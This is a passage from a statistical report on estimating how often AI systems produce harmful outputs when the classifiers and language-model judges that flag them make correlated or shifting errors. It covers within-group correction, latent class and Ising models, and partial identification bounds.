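The formula also shows which changes in content cause no bias. Ameur and colleagues write the difference in sensitivity as a covariance, and the difference in false-positive rate can be written the same way. For each kind of harmless text, let w be its share of the live traffic divided by its share of the calibration set. Then f* − f₀ equals the covariance, across the calibration set's harmless texts, between w and the classifier's false-positive rate on each kind of text. In the example, w is 1.5 for look-alikes and 0.98 for ordinary text.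 A surge of recipes in the live traffic would raise w for recipes, but it would cause no bias if the classifier wrongly flagged recipes as often as other harmless text.

Comparisons between models are reliable only if the biases are about equal. If model A produces more harm than model B, the corrected estimates rank them in the wrong order exactly when B's bias exceeds A's by more than the true difference. For example, if A has a harm rate of 0.2% and look-alikes at 4%, and B has 0.1% and 6%, the estimates are 0.20% for A and 0.54% for B, so the safer model appears much worse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) faces this problem in ranking AI systems. Its evaluator misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark treats the evaluator as stable enough for relative grades, but warns that its errors may differ between attacks, hazards and systems,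 and so may not cancel in every comparison. With a false-positive rate that high, even a small difference in errors between systems could change a close ranking.

Running the judge several times on each output and taking the majority verdict can reduce the bias or increase it. If the verdicts were independent, taking the majority would make the judge's more likely verdict on a text even more likely, whether or not it was correct. A majority of three would cut a false-positive rate of 20% on look-alikes to 10.4%, but it would raise a rate of 60% to 64.8%.

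Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents, where the judge's accuracy depended on the transcript. They supplied the exact average error rates for the calibration data, so errors in measuring those averages could not affect the results. The corrected success rates were wrong by an average of 17 percentage points, and the largest bias for any agent was 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. In 250 runs, the correction never ranked all four agents correctly. A correction that used the judge's error rates for each kind of transcript was wrong by 1.8 points on average, and its intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

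### Correcting within groups of similar text

The remedy follows directly. Divide the traffic into groups of similar text, measure the error rates in each group, correct each group's flag rate, and add up the results. If π_g is group g's share of the live traffic, then

θ = Σ π_g × (p_g − f_g) / (s_g − f_g)

Ameur and colleagues prove that this formula gives the right answer if the calibration set contains both harmful and harmless examples from every group in the live traffic and the classifier is informative in each group. Lee and colleagues propose the same formula for judges that are sensitive to features such as response length.

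The groups have to be recognisable from the text alone. "Text about security and other sensitive subjects" can be a group, and it contains both the look-alikes and the harmful outputs they resemble. The look-alikes can't be a group of their own, because calling an output a look-alike assumes that it is harmless.

Suppose that all 1,000 harmful responses in the example belong to this sensitive group. With look-alikes at 6%, the group has 60,940 responses, of which the classifier flags 12,888, or 21.15%. The correction gives

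(21.15% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) = 1.64%

which is 1,000 responses. In ordinary text, the flag rate equals the false-positive rate of 0.2%, so the correction finds no harm there. The total is 0.1%, the true prevalence, and the rise in look-alikes no longer matters. Even a developer who doesn't correct by group can track the groups' shares, which requires no human labels, and recalibrate when they drift.

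Grouping can also reduce the number of labels needed. As calculated earlier, estimating the false-positive rate precisely enough for a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 310,000 labelled harmless outputs. With look-alikes at 4% and these two groups, about 124,000 are enough, including about 40,000 from sensitive text (again treating the flag rates and sensitivities as known). Fewer are needed because the developer can measure each group's share across all traffic instead of estimating it from the labelled sample.

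But the same problem can occur within a group. Sensitive text includes password advice, malware analysis and chemistry homework, and the classifier won't flag them all equally often. If the mix shifted enough to raise the group's false-positive rate from 20% to 21%, there would be 599 more false alarms. The correction would then add 856 nonexistent harmful responses to the count, raising the estimate from 0.10% to 0.19%.

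### How quickly the labels run out

Finer groups reduce that danger, but each one needs its own harmful and harmless examples. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted agents' transcripts by length, type of task and number of tool calls, which gave 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 groups. They used a group's own error rates if the calibration set had at least five successes and five failures from that group, and the overall error rates otherwise.

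| Calibration labels | Share of target transcripts in usable groups | Average error of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 |
| 4,800 | 81% | 7.7 |

Eight times as many labels cut the error by a little more than half. Five examples is also a very low minimum. If the classifier catches all five harmful outputs, its sensitivity in that group could be anything above about 48%, with 95% confidence. If it passes all five harmless ones, its false-positive rate could be as high as 52%, and a range that wide is useless for estimating a prevalence of 0.1%.

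The shortage is far worse when harm is rare. Getting five harmful examples in each of 48 groups requires at least 240 harmful outputs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, people would have to read about 240,000 random outputs to find that many. They would have to read more to get five in every group, because harmful outputs won't be spread evenly.

Some groups, like the ordinary text in the example, may contain no known harm. The developer can then measure the classifier's false-positive rate there but not its sensitivity. The unknown sensitivity doesn't affect the estimate as long as the group's flag rate equals its false-positive rate. But if the flag rate in ordinary text were 0.21% instead of 0.20%, the 94 extra flags would imply about 105 harmful responses at a sensitivity of 90%, and about 960 at a sensitivity of 10%. The second figure would almost double the total.

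If neither error rate is known in some groups, and nothing else limits how much harm they contain, the estimate becomes a range as wide as those groups' share of the traffic. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the groups with known error rates contribute 44.5 percentage points to an agent's success rate, and the remaining groups make up 20% of its transcripts, so the success rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, but applying the error rates from short transcripts to all the others gave 43.1%, which is outside the range. For harmful output with a prevalence of 0.1%, a group with 1% of the traffic and unknown error rates would produce a range ten times as wide as the prevalence.

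### Latent class models with covariates

A developer who lacks labels could try the Dawid-Skene approach within each group. Statisticians call this a *latent class model with covariates*. The latent classes are the hidden true states, and the covariates are observed features, such as subject or length, that the prevalence and every rater's error rates may depend on.

With three raters, the explicit solution from the previous section applies to each group separately. Ameur and colleagues prove that it recovers each group's prevalence and error rates if its conditions, including independent errors, hold within every group. θ is then the average of the groups' prevalences, weighted by each group's share of the traffic.

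Grouping helps this method in the groups where harm is more common. In the example with look-alikes at 4%, the prevalence within sensitive text is 2.4%, and harm at that level is much easier to detect from the raters' agreements than harm at 0.1%. But ordinary text in the example contains no harm, so the equations for that group have no unique solution. If it contained a little harm, there would be a unique solution, but an extremely imprecise one. Label swapping also becomes a separate problem in each group, because a classifier can be better than chance overall and worse than chance on, say, fiction.

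Solving the model separately for each group becomes unwieldy when there are many groups. With three raters, the 48 groups above would need 48 × 7 = 336 unknowns. Analysts can instead assume that each feature shifts the log-odds of harm, and of each kind of error, by a fixed amount. Length, type of task and number of tool calls then need 9 coefficients for each of the seven quantities, or 63 in total, and the estimates for groups with few outputs also draw on data from other groups. This requires a stronger assumption, because length must have the same effect on the log-odds of a false alarm in cybersecurity as in chemistry. Identification also requires extra conditions, as Ameur and colleagues point out. For example, the features must vary enough, and separately enough, to tell their effects apart.

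### Does the correction survive distribution shift?

Lee and colleagues state that the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains unbiased under "distribution shift", but they let only the share of correct answers differ between the calibration data and the data under test. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both data sets, so their claim does not contradict this section, where those rates can differ.

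They are right under that assumption. If harmful responses in the running example doubled to 0.2% while look-alikes stayed at 4% of harmless responses, the corrected estimate would be 0.2%. Their simulation used the same assumption, so it could not have revealed a problem caused by changing content.

Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both data sets. This ensures that the same text is treated alike, but the error rates can still differ between the data sets, because each rate is an average over all texts with the same true state and depends on which texts are included. In the look-alike example, the false-positive rate rises by 40% even though the classifier doesn't change.

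They acknowledge in an appendix that length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption, and suggest correcting within groups. The dispute is therefore about how widely the headline claim applies, not about the mathematics. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* distinguishes *label shift*, a change in how common each true state is, from *covariate shift*, a change in other features, such as the style of the responses. It leaves robustness to both for future work. The Rogan-Gladen correction handles label shift when the content within each true state stays the same, but can fail under covariate shift.

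The earlier advice that a developer can add extra harmful examples to the calibration set without distorting the correction holds only if those examples resemble the harmful outputs in live traffic. If they all come from red-teaming exercises, the developer will measure the classifier's sensitivity to red-teamers' material. Including too few harmless examples that look harmful would distort the correction more.

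Lee and colleagues call the assumption "mild and realistic". Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call much the same assumption strong, but they relied on it. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback in most cases, but typically caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A regression that assumed each judge had the same error rates for every model's feedback, calibrated with human labels for five models' feedback, estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. The best voting scheme was off by up to 2.8 points.

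In the web-agent analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, applying the average error rates to a new agent gave biases between −18.6 and +9.7 points. Part of the difference may lie in the tasks. All the models in the feedback study commented on the same 366 programs, so the judges saw similar material each time, while web agents can produce transcripts of very different lengths and kinds. Live traffic is more like the web-agent case because users decide what to ask and their requests change from week to week. An error of 1.2 points is small when about 90% of the feedback is valid, but in live traffic with a harm rate of 0.1%, it would be twelve times the rate being measured.

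## What goes wrong when raters make the same mistakes?

Different classifiers often mislabel the same texts. If two classifiers both flag harmless advice on defending a network, the Dawid-Skene model treats their agreement as evidence of harm. The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that raters make errors independently of each other given a text's true label. This assumption fails when several raters find the same texts difficult.

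### How content links the raters' errors

Suppose that two raters err independently on any particular kind of text, but that some kinds are harder than others. Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the probabilities that they flag a harmless text of kind x, and write X_j for rater j's label, as before. The covariance of their labels among harmless outputs has two parts. One is the average covariance within each kind of text, which is zero here. The other is the covariance of the two flag probabilities across kinds. So

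Cov(X₁, X₂ | harmless) = Cov(g₁(x), g₂(x) | harmless)

and the same holds among harmful outputs. The covariance is zero if either rater flags every kind of harmless text equally often. It is positive if both raters tend to flag the same kinds.

In an earlier example, look-alikes made up 4% of harmless responses, and the classifier flagged 20% of them but only 0.2% of ordinary text. For two such classifiers, the covariance among harmless responses is

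0.04 × 0.96 × (0.20 − 0.002)² = 0.0015

As calculated earlier, real harm contributes a covariance of only about 0.0008, so about two thirds of the total comes from shared false alarms. If three such classifiers label the traffic, the explicit three-rater solution gives a prevalence of 1.2% (the true value is 0.1%), a sensitivity of 44% (true value 90%), and a false-positive rate of 0.55% (true value 0.99%). *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives such a solution for three medical tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

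When harm is rare, very little dependence is enough to do this. In the running example, with a false-positive rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.08 between two classifiers' false alarms produces as much covariance as all the real harm. If 20% of outputs were harmful, even perfectly correlated false alarms would produce less than a tenth as much covariance as the harm.

### A wrong answer that fits perfectly

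With three kinds of text and three different flag rates, a fourth or fifth rater would at least reveal that the model doesn't fit. There is a worse case, in which no number of raters would. Suppose that every rater is equally likely to flag a harmful output and a look-alike:

| Kind of response | Number in a million | Each rater flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 (0.1%) | 90% |
| Look-alike | 5,000 (0.5%) | 90% |
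| Other harmless | 994,000 (99.4%) | 0.5% |

The raters err independently within each row. If there are R of them, the probability that a particular k of them flag an output and the others pass it is

0.001 × 0.9^k × 0.1^(R−k) + 0.005 × 0.9^k × 0.1^(R−k) + 0.994 × 0.005^k × 0.995^(R−k)

The first two terms differ only in their first factor, so they add up to 0.006 × 0.9^k × 0.1^(R−k). The resulting expression is exactly the Dawid-Skene formula for a prevalence of 0.6%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. With three or more raters, these are the only values that fit, apart from those produced by swapping the two labels.

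| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| Harmful share of outputs that three raters all flag | 17% | more than 99.99% |

The model has divided the outputs into two groups, as it should, but the groups are "looks harmful" and "looks harmless". No one could detect this from the labels, and every check of fit would pass, including the comparison of covariance products that four raters make possible. With a million responses, the 95% interval would run from about 0.58% to 0.62%. If the developer eliminated all harmful output, the estimate would fall only to 0.5%. If look-alikes doubled instead, it would rise to 1.1%.

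Bringing in a better rater doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one of three classifiers is replaced by a careful auditor who flags 90% of harmful outputs, 10% of look-alikes and 0.1% of everything else. The two remaining classifiers still can't distinguish harmful outputs from look-alikes, so within the "looks harmful" group their labels are independent of the auditor's. The model again fits perfectly with a prevalence of 0.6%. The auditor flags 900 harmful outputs and 500 look-alikes out of the 6,000 in that group, so the model estimates the auditor's sensitivity as 23% instead of 90%. A developer who believed these estimates might well dismiss the only rater who can recognise look-alikes. Counting the auditor's flags would give a prevalence of 0.24%, which is much closer to the truth than the model's 0.6%.

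### Which way the estimates go wrong

Error rates usually come out too low. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives a short proof of this, building on a 1988 result by the psychologist John Uebersax. Some truly harmless outputs fall into the model's harmless group and the rest into its harmful group. A rater's real false-positive rate is therefore a weighted average of the flag rates in the two groups. The lower of those two rates is the model's estimate of the false-positive rate, and an average can't be below its lowest component. In the look-alike example, 99.5% of harmless outputs are in the first group and 0.5% in the second:

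0.995 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 90% = 0.95%

The same argument applies to missed harm. It requires that raters flag the model's harmful group at least as often as its harmless group and that, within each group, the labels not depend on the true state. The careful auditor violates the second requirement, so the estimate of that auditor's miss rate is too high (77% instead of 10%).

Spencer reports data on hearing tests that Pepe and Janes had analysed, where a reference test also showed who was really impaired. Three tests on 666 people had false-positive rates of 40%, 36% and 54%. From the labels alone, the model estimated these rates at 13%, 13% and 31%. It also underestimated all three miss rates and overestimated the prevalence of impairment, at 54% instead of 42%. A user without the reference test would have had no reason to suspect these errors.

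The model can also underestimate prevalence when raters share misses rather than false alarms. In a survey that Spencer describes, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about bad grades, and the researchers checked the answers against the registrar's records. The first question missed 26% of those who had received a D or an F, but the model estimated that it missed only 2%. Someone who hides a bad grade on one question presumably hides it on the others too, and the model then counts that person as having had no bad grade. The published rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had received such a grade, while the model's estimates imply 45%.

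For AI outputs, shared misses might come from coded language that every rater takes for ordinary text. If half of the 1,000 harmful responses were like that and there were no look-alikes, the fitted prevalence would be 0.05%, and the fitted sensitivity would still be 90% even though the true sensitivity was 45%. That is a serious error, but shared misses can lower the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, the true prevalence. Shared false alarms can raise it by much more, because there are far more harmless responses than harmful ones.

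### Do language-model judges share their mistakes?

They do, according to two studies from 2026, though neither measured false alarms in live traffic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task called natural language inference: deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

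k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), while a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. Across four data sets, the Dawid-Skene model and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

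The judges may fail together partly because some items are harder for everybody. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained 7% of the gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. But human disagreement is only one measure of difficulty, and items that are hard for models may be easy for people. Half of the answers on the items that all nine judges got wrong were a mistaken "contradiction", which suggests that the judges share a bias toward that answer as well as a lack of skill. Such a bias is closer to the look-alike problem than random difficulty would be.

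Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. Their main panel had ten judges, using five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation of the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time on a shared set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

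Those three models come from three different companies, so using judges from several providers doesn't guarantee independence. Mixing strong and weak models worked better by this measure. The most capable models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But on the 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5%) than that of the three strong models (93.3%). A weak judge may disagree with a strong one simply because it makes additional mistakes.

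The correlation between two raters' false alarms in the look-alike example is 0.42, which is within the range these studies found, so the example isn't extreme. The studies used tasks where errors are common and the two answers are about equally frequent. The correlation might be higher or lower for false alarms on ordinary traffic, so a developer would need to measure it there. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a correlation of 0.07, as found between strong and weak judges, would produce nearly as much covariance as real harm does.

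An average correlation can also be misleading. To simulate a group of judges failing together, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels for up to 20% of the data, choosing pairs on which judges that favour an answer's position had backed the rejected response. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel seem more independent. The average fell because one group was now wrong where the others were often right.

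The effective number of judges describes how much the average of the votes fluctuates, not how biased a prevalence estimate is. In the look-alike example, the fitted prevalence stays at 0.6% no matter how many judges there are or how many outputs they read.

### Can the labels reveal the dependence?

Even when a check detects dependence between tests, it can point to the wrong pair. In simulations of four tests, Okkaoglu and colleagues found that overall checks often miss dependence. They also examined tools meant to find the pair responsible. In all their data sets, tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same sick people, and tests 3 and 4 were independent. A common tool plots the difference between each pair's observed correlation and the correlation the model predicts. It pointed to the right pair 12% of the time, and 65% of the time it pointed to tests 3 and 4.

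This happens because the model fits the pair of tests that agrees most, usually the dependent pair, by overestimating the sensitivity of both tests, on average by about 9 percentage points. The model then no longer fits the other pair. Stronger dependence pulled the model further towards the dependent pair, which made the tool less likely to identify that pair correctly. The tool worked as intended mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, because the model then fitted tests 3 and 4 instead. An analyst who added a dependence term wherever the plot suggested one would often add it for the wrong tests.

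Statisticians have proposed many models that allow for dependence between raters' errors, but choosing among them is difficult. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing likelihoods may not reveal which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for studying tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, defines "few" as ten or fewer. Few developers would run more than ten different classifiers on the same traffic.

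Models that predict the data almost equally well can give different estimates of a test's accuracy. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed data from 320 patients in Thailand to compare models for five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. One model allowed dependence between tests among infected patients, another among uninfected patients, and a third among both. The third predicted the data best, but the other two came close. The models estimated that a laboratory culture detects 60%, 74% and 67% of infections, respectively. The intervals overlap widely because there were so few patients, but more patients would not necessarily have settled which model was right.

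### Random effects

The models in that comparison use a *random effect*, which is a hidden score for each patient, or here for each output. A high score might mean that a harmless output looks very suspicious. For each true state, the log-odds that rater j flags output i are

α_j + β_j × z_i

where z_i is the hidden score, α_j sets the rater's flag rate for a typical output and β_j sets how strongly the rater responds to the score. If every β_j is zero, the raters are independent again. In exchange for allowing dependence, the model assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and usually that one score accounts for all the dependence. Two separate pairs of raters, each with its own blind spot, would need two scores.

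Keddie and colleagues tested such models on simulated data with 500 people, half of them infected. Four blood tests tended to miss the same infections, while a culture's errors were independent of theirs. When the analysis ignored the dependence between the blood tests, the 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of the data sets. As in the careful auditor's case, this is probably because when the culture found an infection that all the blood tests missed, the model tended to count that correct result as a false alarm. When the model included a random effect for infected people, the intervals contained the true value in 97% of the data sets. But the data were simulated with the same kind of random effect that the model assumed, which is the most favourable test it could have.

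In the same simulations, treating the culture as perfect was much worse than assuming independence. It understated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and its intervals for specificity never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming independence, even wrongly, is better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. That is good advice for tests like theirs, where the culture missed about a third of infections, but it doesn't hold generally. With look-alikes, for example, counting the careful auditor's flags gives a prevalence of 0.24%, while assuming independence gives 0.6%.

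A random effect would not help in the look-alike example either. The model already fits the data perfectly with every β_j at zero. No other values can fit better, so the developer has no reason based on the data to choose them.

### Log-linear and Ising models

Another approach adds a term for each pair of raters. In a *log-linear model*, the logarithm of the expected count for each combination of labels within a hidden state is, up to a constant,

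Σ_j λ_j X_j + Σ_(j<k) λ_jk X_j X_k

The term λ_jk measures how much more often raters j and k flag the same output than their individual rates would suggest. Setting every λ_jk to zero gives the Dawid-Skene model. The model with these terms assumes that all dependence comes from pairs of raters and that the analyst knows which pairs. Four raters give 15 free frequencies, while the model has 15 unknowns if it includes every pair in one of the two states and 21 if it includes every pair in both.

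Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data based on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis, childhood tuberculosis and melioidosis. When they specified which pairs of tests were dependent, the model's estimates were generally much less biased than those that assumed independence. However, in the simulations based on childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 children, even the correct model overestimated one test's sensitivity by 7 percentage points on average.

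When the pairs are unknown, an analyst can include all of them with a *shrinkage prior*, which pulls each pair's term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked about as well as knowing the pairs when dependence existed only among sick people. When it existed among both sick and healthy people, the estimates were more biased, and with 5,000 people the computation failed to converge in roughly half the data sets. AI outputs present this harder case, because raters can share both false alarms and misses. A shrinkage prior would also favour the wrong answer in the look-alike example, because that answer requires no pair terms.

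In the simulations based on HIV tests, the independence model fitted the data badly but its estimates were unbiased, probably because the two tests outside the dependent pair each caught more than 99% of infections. So a model's fit, whether bad as it was here or perfect as in the look-alike example, doesn't prove whether its prevalence estimate is right.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applies the same formula to language-model judges. Physicists call it an *Ising model*, and it originally described neighbouring magnets that tend to point the same way. The paper distinguishes two versions of the model. If the pair terms are the same for both true states, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted sum, but the weights allow for the overlap between judges. If the pair terms differ between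 the states, agreement itself carries information about the true state, so the best rule also has to consider pairs of votes.

The team gives an example with three judges. The first and third usually agree, and the second usually differs from them. Suppose the second and third vote "yes" and the first votes "no". A calculation that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives a 97% probability that "yes" is right. Including the pair terms lowers this to 4%, because the second and third judges almost never vote "yes" together when "yes" is right. When they do vote "yes" together, "no" is probably the right answer.

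They also prove that adding judges does not always fix the problem. Their main result covers a case where every judge is better than chance. When the correct answer is "no", the votes lean moderately towards "no". When it is "yes", the votes are more lopsided, usually towards "yes" but sometimes towards "no". A rule that assumes the judges make mistakes independently gets the "yes" items with lopsided "no" votes wrong however many judges there are, so its error rate never falls to zero. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the vote is very lopsided, in either direction, becomes almost always right as the panel grows.

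This *separation result* compares the two rules when both are given the true probabilities. It doesn't show that anyone could learn those probabilities from unlabelled votes. It also depends on the two states producing different patterns of agreement. Harmful outputs and look-alikes produce the same pattern, so the better rule couldn't use it to tell them apart.

In practice, the team's method improved accuracy. When six language models judged whether online comments were toxic, the Ising model with different pair terms for the two states was right 79% of the time, and the one with shared pair terms 77%. A weighted vote that assumed independence reached 72% and a plain majority 69%. Gains were similar in judging whether a passage answers a question and whether a summary is correct. Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation cannot help is therefore too broad, since it rests on methods that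 don't model the dependence between judges. But Hossain and colleagues tried two other ways of allowing for shared errors on eight collections of factual claims, and neither beat a plain majority.

The toxicity result is encouraging for sorting individual comments, but it is weak evidence about estimating a rare harm rate. The researchers drew equal numbers of comments from four levels of toxicity, so half of them were toxic. If only 0.1% were toxic, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. A model could also gain several points of accuracy and still be unable to tell toxic comments from, say, harmless quotations of them.

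### Why some true labels are needed

Each of these models gets an answer by assuming in advance that some kinds of dependence are absent. With R raters, a model that allowed every kind of dependence would have 2^(R+1) − 1 unknowns but only 2^R − 1 free frequencies to estimate them from, and each additional rater would double the shortfall.

True labels for a few outputs can reveal shared mistakes that adding more raters would not. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that even a small percentage of definitive test results made their estimates of error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the look-alike example, a developer could have people read 100 outputs chosen at random from those that all three classifiers flagged. About 17 would be harmful, while the model predicts that practically all of them are, so an afternoon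 of reading would expose the mistake. But this only works if the readers can recognise look-alikes. If they flagged look-alikes as often as the classifiers do, they would call about 90 of the 100 outputs harmful, and the developer would probably take this as confirmation that the model was right.

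## What can be concluded without assuming independent errors?

If a developer knows nothing about how the raters' errors are related, it can learn nothing about the prevalence from their labels, however many raters there are. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for language models that label text, and works out what more can be concluded with outside evidence about the error rates. Such evidence usually narrows the prevalence to a range, not a single figure, which statisticians call *partial identification*.

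### Why labels alone fit any prevalence

Let r be a combination of labels, such as "A and B flag, C passes". Write P(r) for the share of all outputs that get this combination, P₁(r) for the share among harmful outputs and P₀(r) for the share among harmless ones. However the errors are related,

P(r) = θ × P₁(r) + (1 − θ) × P₀(r)

The Dawid-Skene model estimates prevalence from this equation by assuming that P₁ and P₀ are products of the individual raters' probabilities. Without that assumption they can be any distributions, so we can set both equal to P. The right side is then θP(r) + (1 − θ)P(r), which equals P(r) for every θ from 0 to 1, so every prevalence fits the labels perfectly.

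In this solution, each combination of labels is as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones. The raters may still agree often, because they could all be reacting to something unrelated to harm, such as swearing. The proof would be the same with a hundred more raters, since they would only make r longer.

It doesn't help to assume, as developers will want to, that harmful outputs get at least as many flags as harmless ones. Chen and colleagues consider several versions of this assumption, some about the average number of votes and some about the whole distribution. All of them allow a tie, and the solution above is a tie. Ruling out ties wouldn't help either, since the difference could still be arbitrarily small. The developer needs a minimum size for the difference, which can't be determined from the votes.

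Chen and colleagues show that, for a method's 95% confidence intervals to stay valid under any kind of dependence between errors, they must run from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples. Any method that gets a narrow interval from unlabelled votes therefore relies on an assumption about the errors.

### Limits on the error rates

Suppose that outside evidence shows a classifier's sensitivity to be at least a and its specificity at least b. The classifier then flags at least a share a of the harmful outputs, so the flag rate p is at least θa. It flags at most all of the harmful outputs and a share 1 − b of the harmless ones, so p is at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Solving both for θ gives

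(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. In the running example, p is 1.089%. If the developer knows only that a = 0.7 and b = 0.985, the lower limit is −0.00411 / 0.985, which becomes 0, and the upper limit is 0.01089 / 0.7 = 1.56%.

The developer can't rule out either end of the range. A specificity of 98.5% allows about 15,000 false alarms in a million responses, and there are only 10,890 flags, so all of them could be false. At the other end, all 10,890 flags could be correct and the classifier could have missed 30% of all harmful responses, for a total of about 15,560. Chen and colleagues prove that a single yes-or-no label can't give a narrower range without further evidence.

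Raising a can't bring the upper limit below the flag rate of 1.089%, because neither a nor b sets a minimum number of false alarms. The lower limit stays at zero until the developer can show that the false-positive rate is below the flag rate.

The range doesn't depend on how raters' errors are related, but it requires a and b to hold for the live traffic. The earlier classifier flags 20% of look-alikes and 0.2% of other harmless text. If look-alikes rise to 8% of harmless responses, its false-positive rate becomes 1.78%, above the permitted 1.5%. The flag rate becomes 1.87%, and the range runs from 0.38% to 2.7%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%.

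Each classifier gives its own range, and the true prevalence must lie in all of them. If two ranges don't overlap, at least one of the limits is wrong for this traffic. This check is useful for common events, but when harm is rare, most of the ranges will start at zero, and ranges that start at zero always overlap.

The evidence for a and b usually comes from human labels, which can themselves be wrong. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on a test's error rates when the reference test's error rates are known but the two tests' errors may be related in any way. In the 1,000 invented outputs used earlier to show the EM algorithm, the auditor misses 50 of the 200 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones. Classifier A flags 145 of the outputs that the auditor flags and 235 of those that the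 auditor passes.

If the 145 include all 40 of the auditor's false alarms, and A caught none of the 50 harmful outputs that the auditor missed, A caught only 105 of the 200 harmful outputs. If the 145 include no false alarms and A caught all 50, it caught 195. Its sensitivity is therefore between 52.5% and 97.5%, whereas assuming independence gave exactly 90%. Its false-positive rate is between 23.1% and 34.4%. A flagged 380 outputs in all, so the more harmful outputs it caught, the fewer false alarms it raised. Obradović shows that ignoring this link makes the range for prevalence wider than necessary.

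One can narrow such ranges by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the reference is wrong, the other test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. This is plausible for two swab tests of the same sample. In the invented data, it would narrow the range for A's sensitivity to between 52.5% and 75%, which excludes the true value of 90%. The assumption is false there because A and the auditor err independently.

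### Agreement between named models

Chen and colleagues also derive limits on θ from events, such as two trusted models both flagging an output. If at least a share ρ of the outputs in event A are harmful, then θ ≥ ρ × P(A). If at least a share λ of the outputs in event B are harmless, then θ ≤ 1 − λ × P(B).

In the running example, two classifiers with independent errors both flag about 910 responses, of which 810 are harmful. If a human check showed that at least 80% of the responses flagged by both were harmful, the prevalence would be at least 0.073%. Both classifiers pass about 979,000 responses. If at least 99.9% of those were harmless, the prevalence would be at most 2.2%. This upper limit is high because it allows for the possibility that every response flagged by either classifier is harmful.

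A developer may instead know that the share of harmless outputs that trigger the agreement is at most α. Then θ ≥ (P(A) − α) / (1 − α). In the example, the true share is 0.01%. The lower limit on θ is 0.04% with α = 0.05% and zero with α = 0.1%, so this version needs a very precise α when harm is rare.

The developer has to measure ρ for the agreement in question, because even unanimous flags can be mostly wrong. In the look-alike example, only 17% of them were correct. Chen and colleagues also say the developer should choose the events before looking at the traffic. A developer who instead tries twenty events and keeps the one with the highest lower limit needs limits for ρ that hold for all twenty at once.

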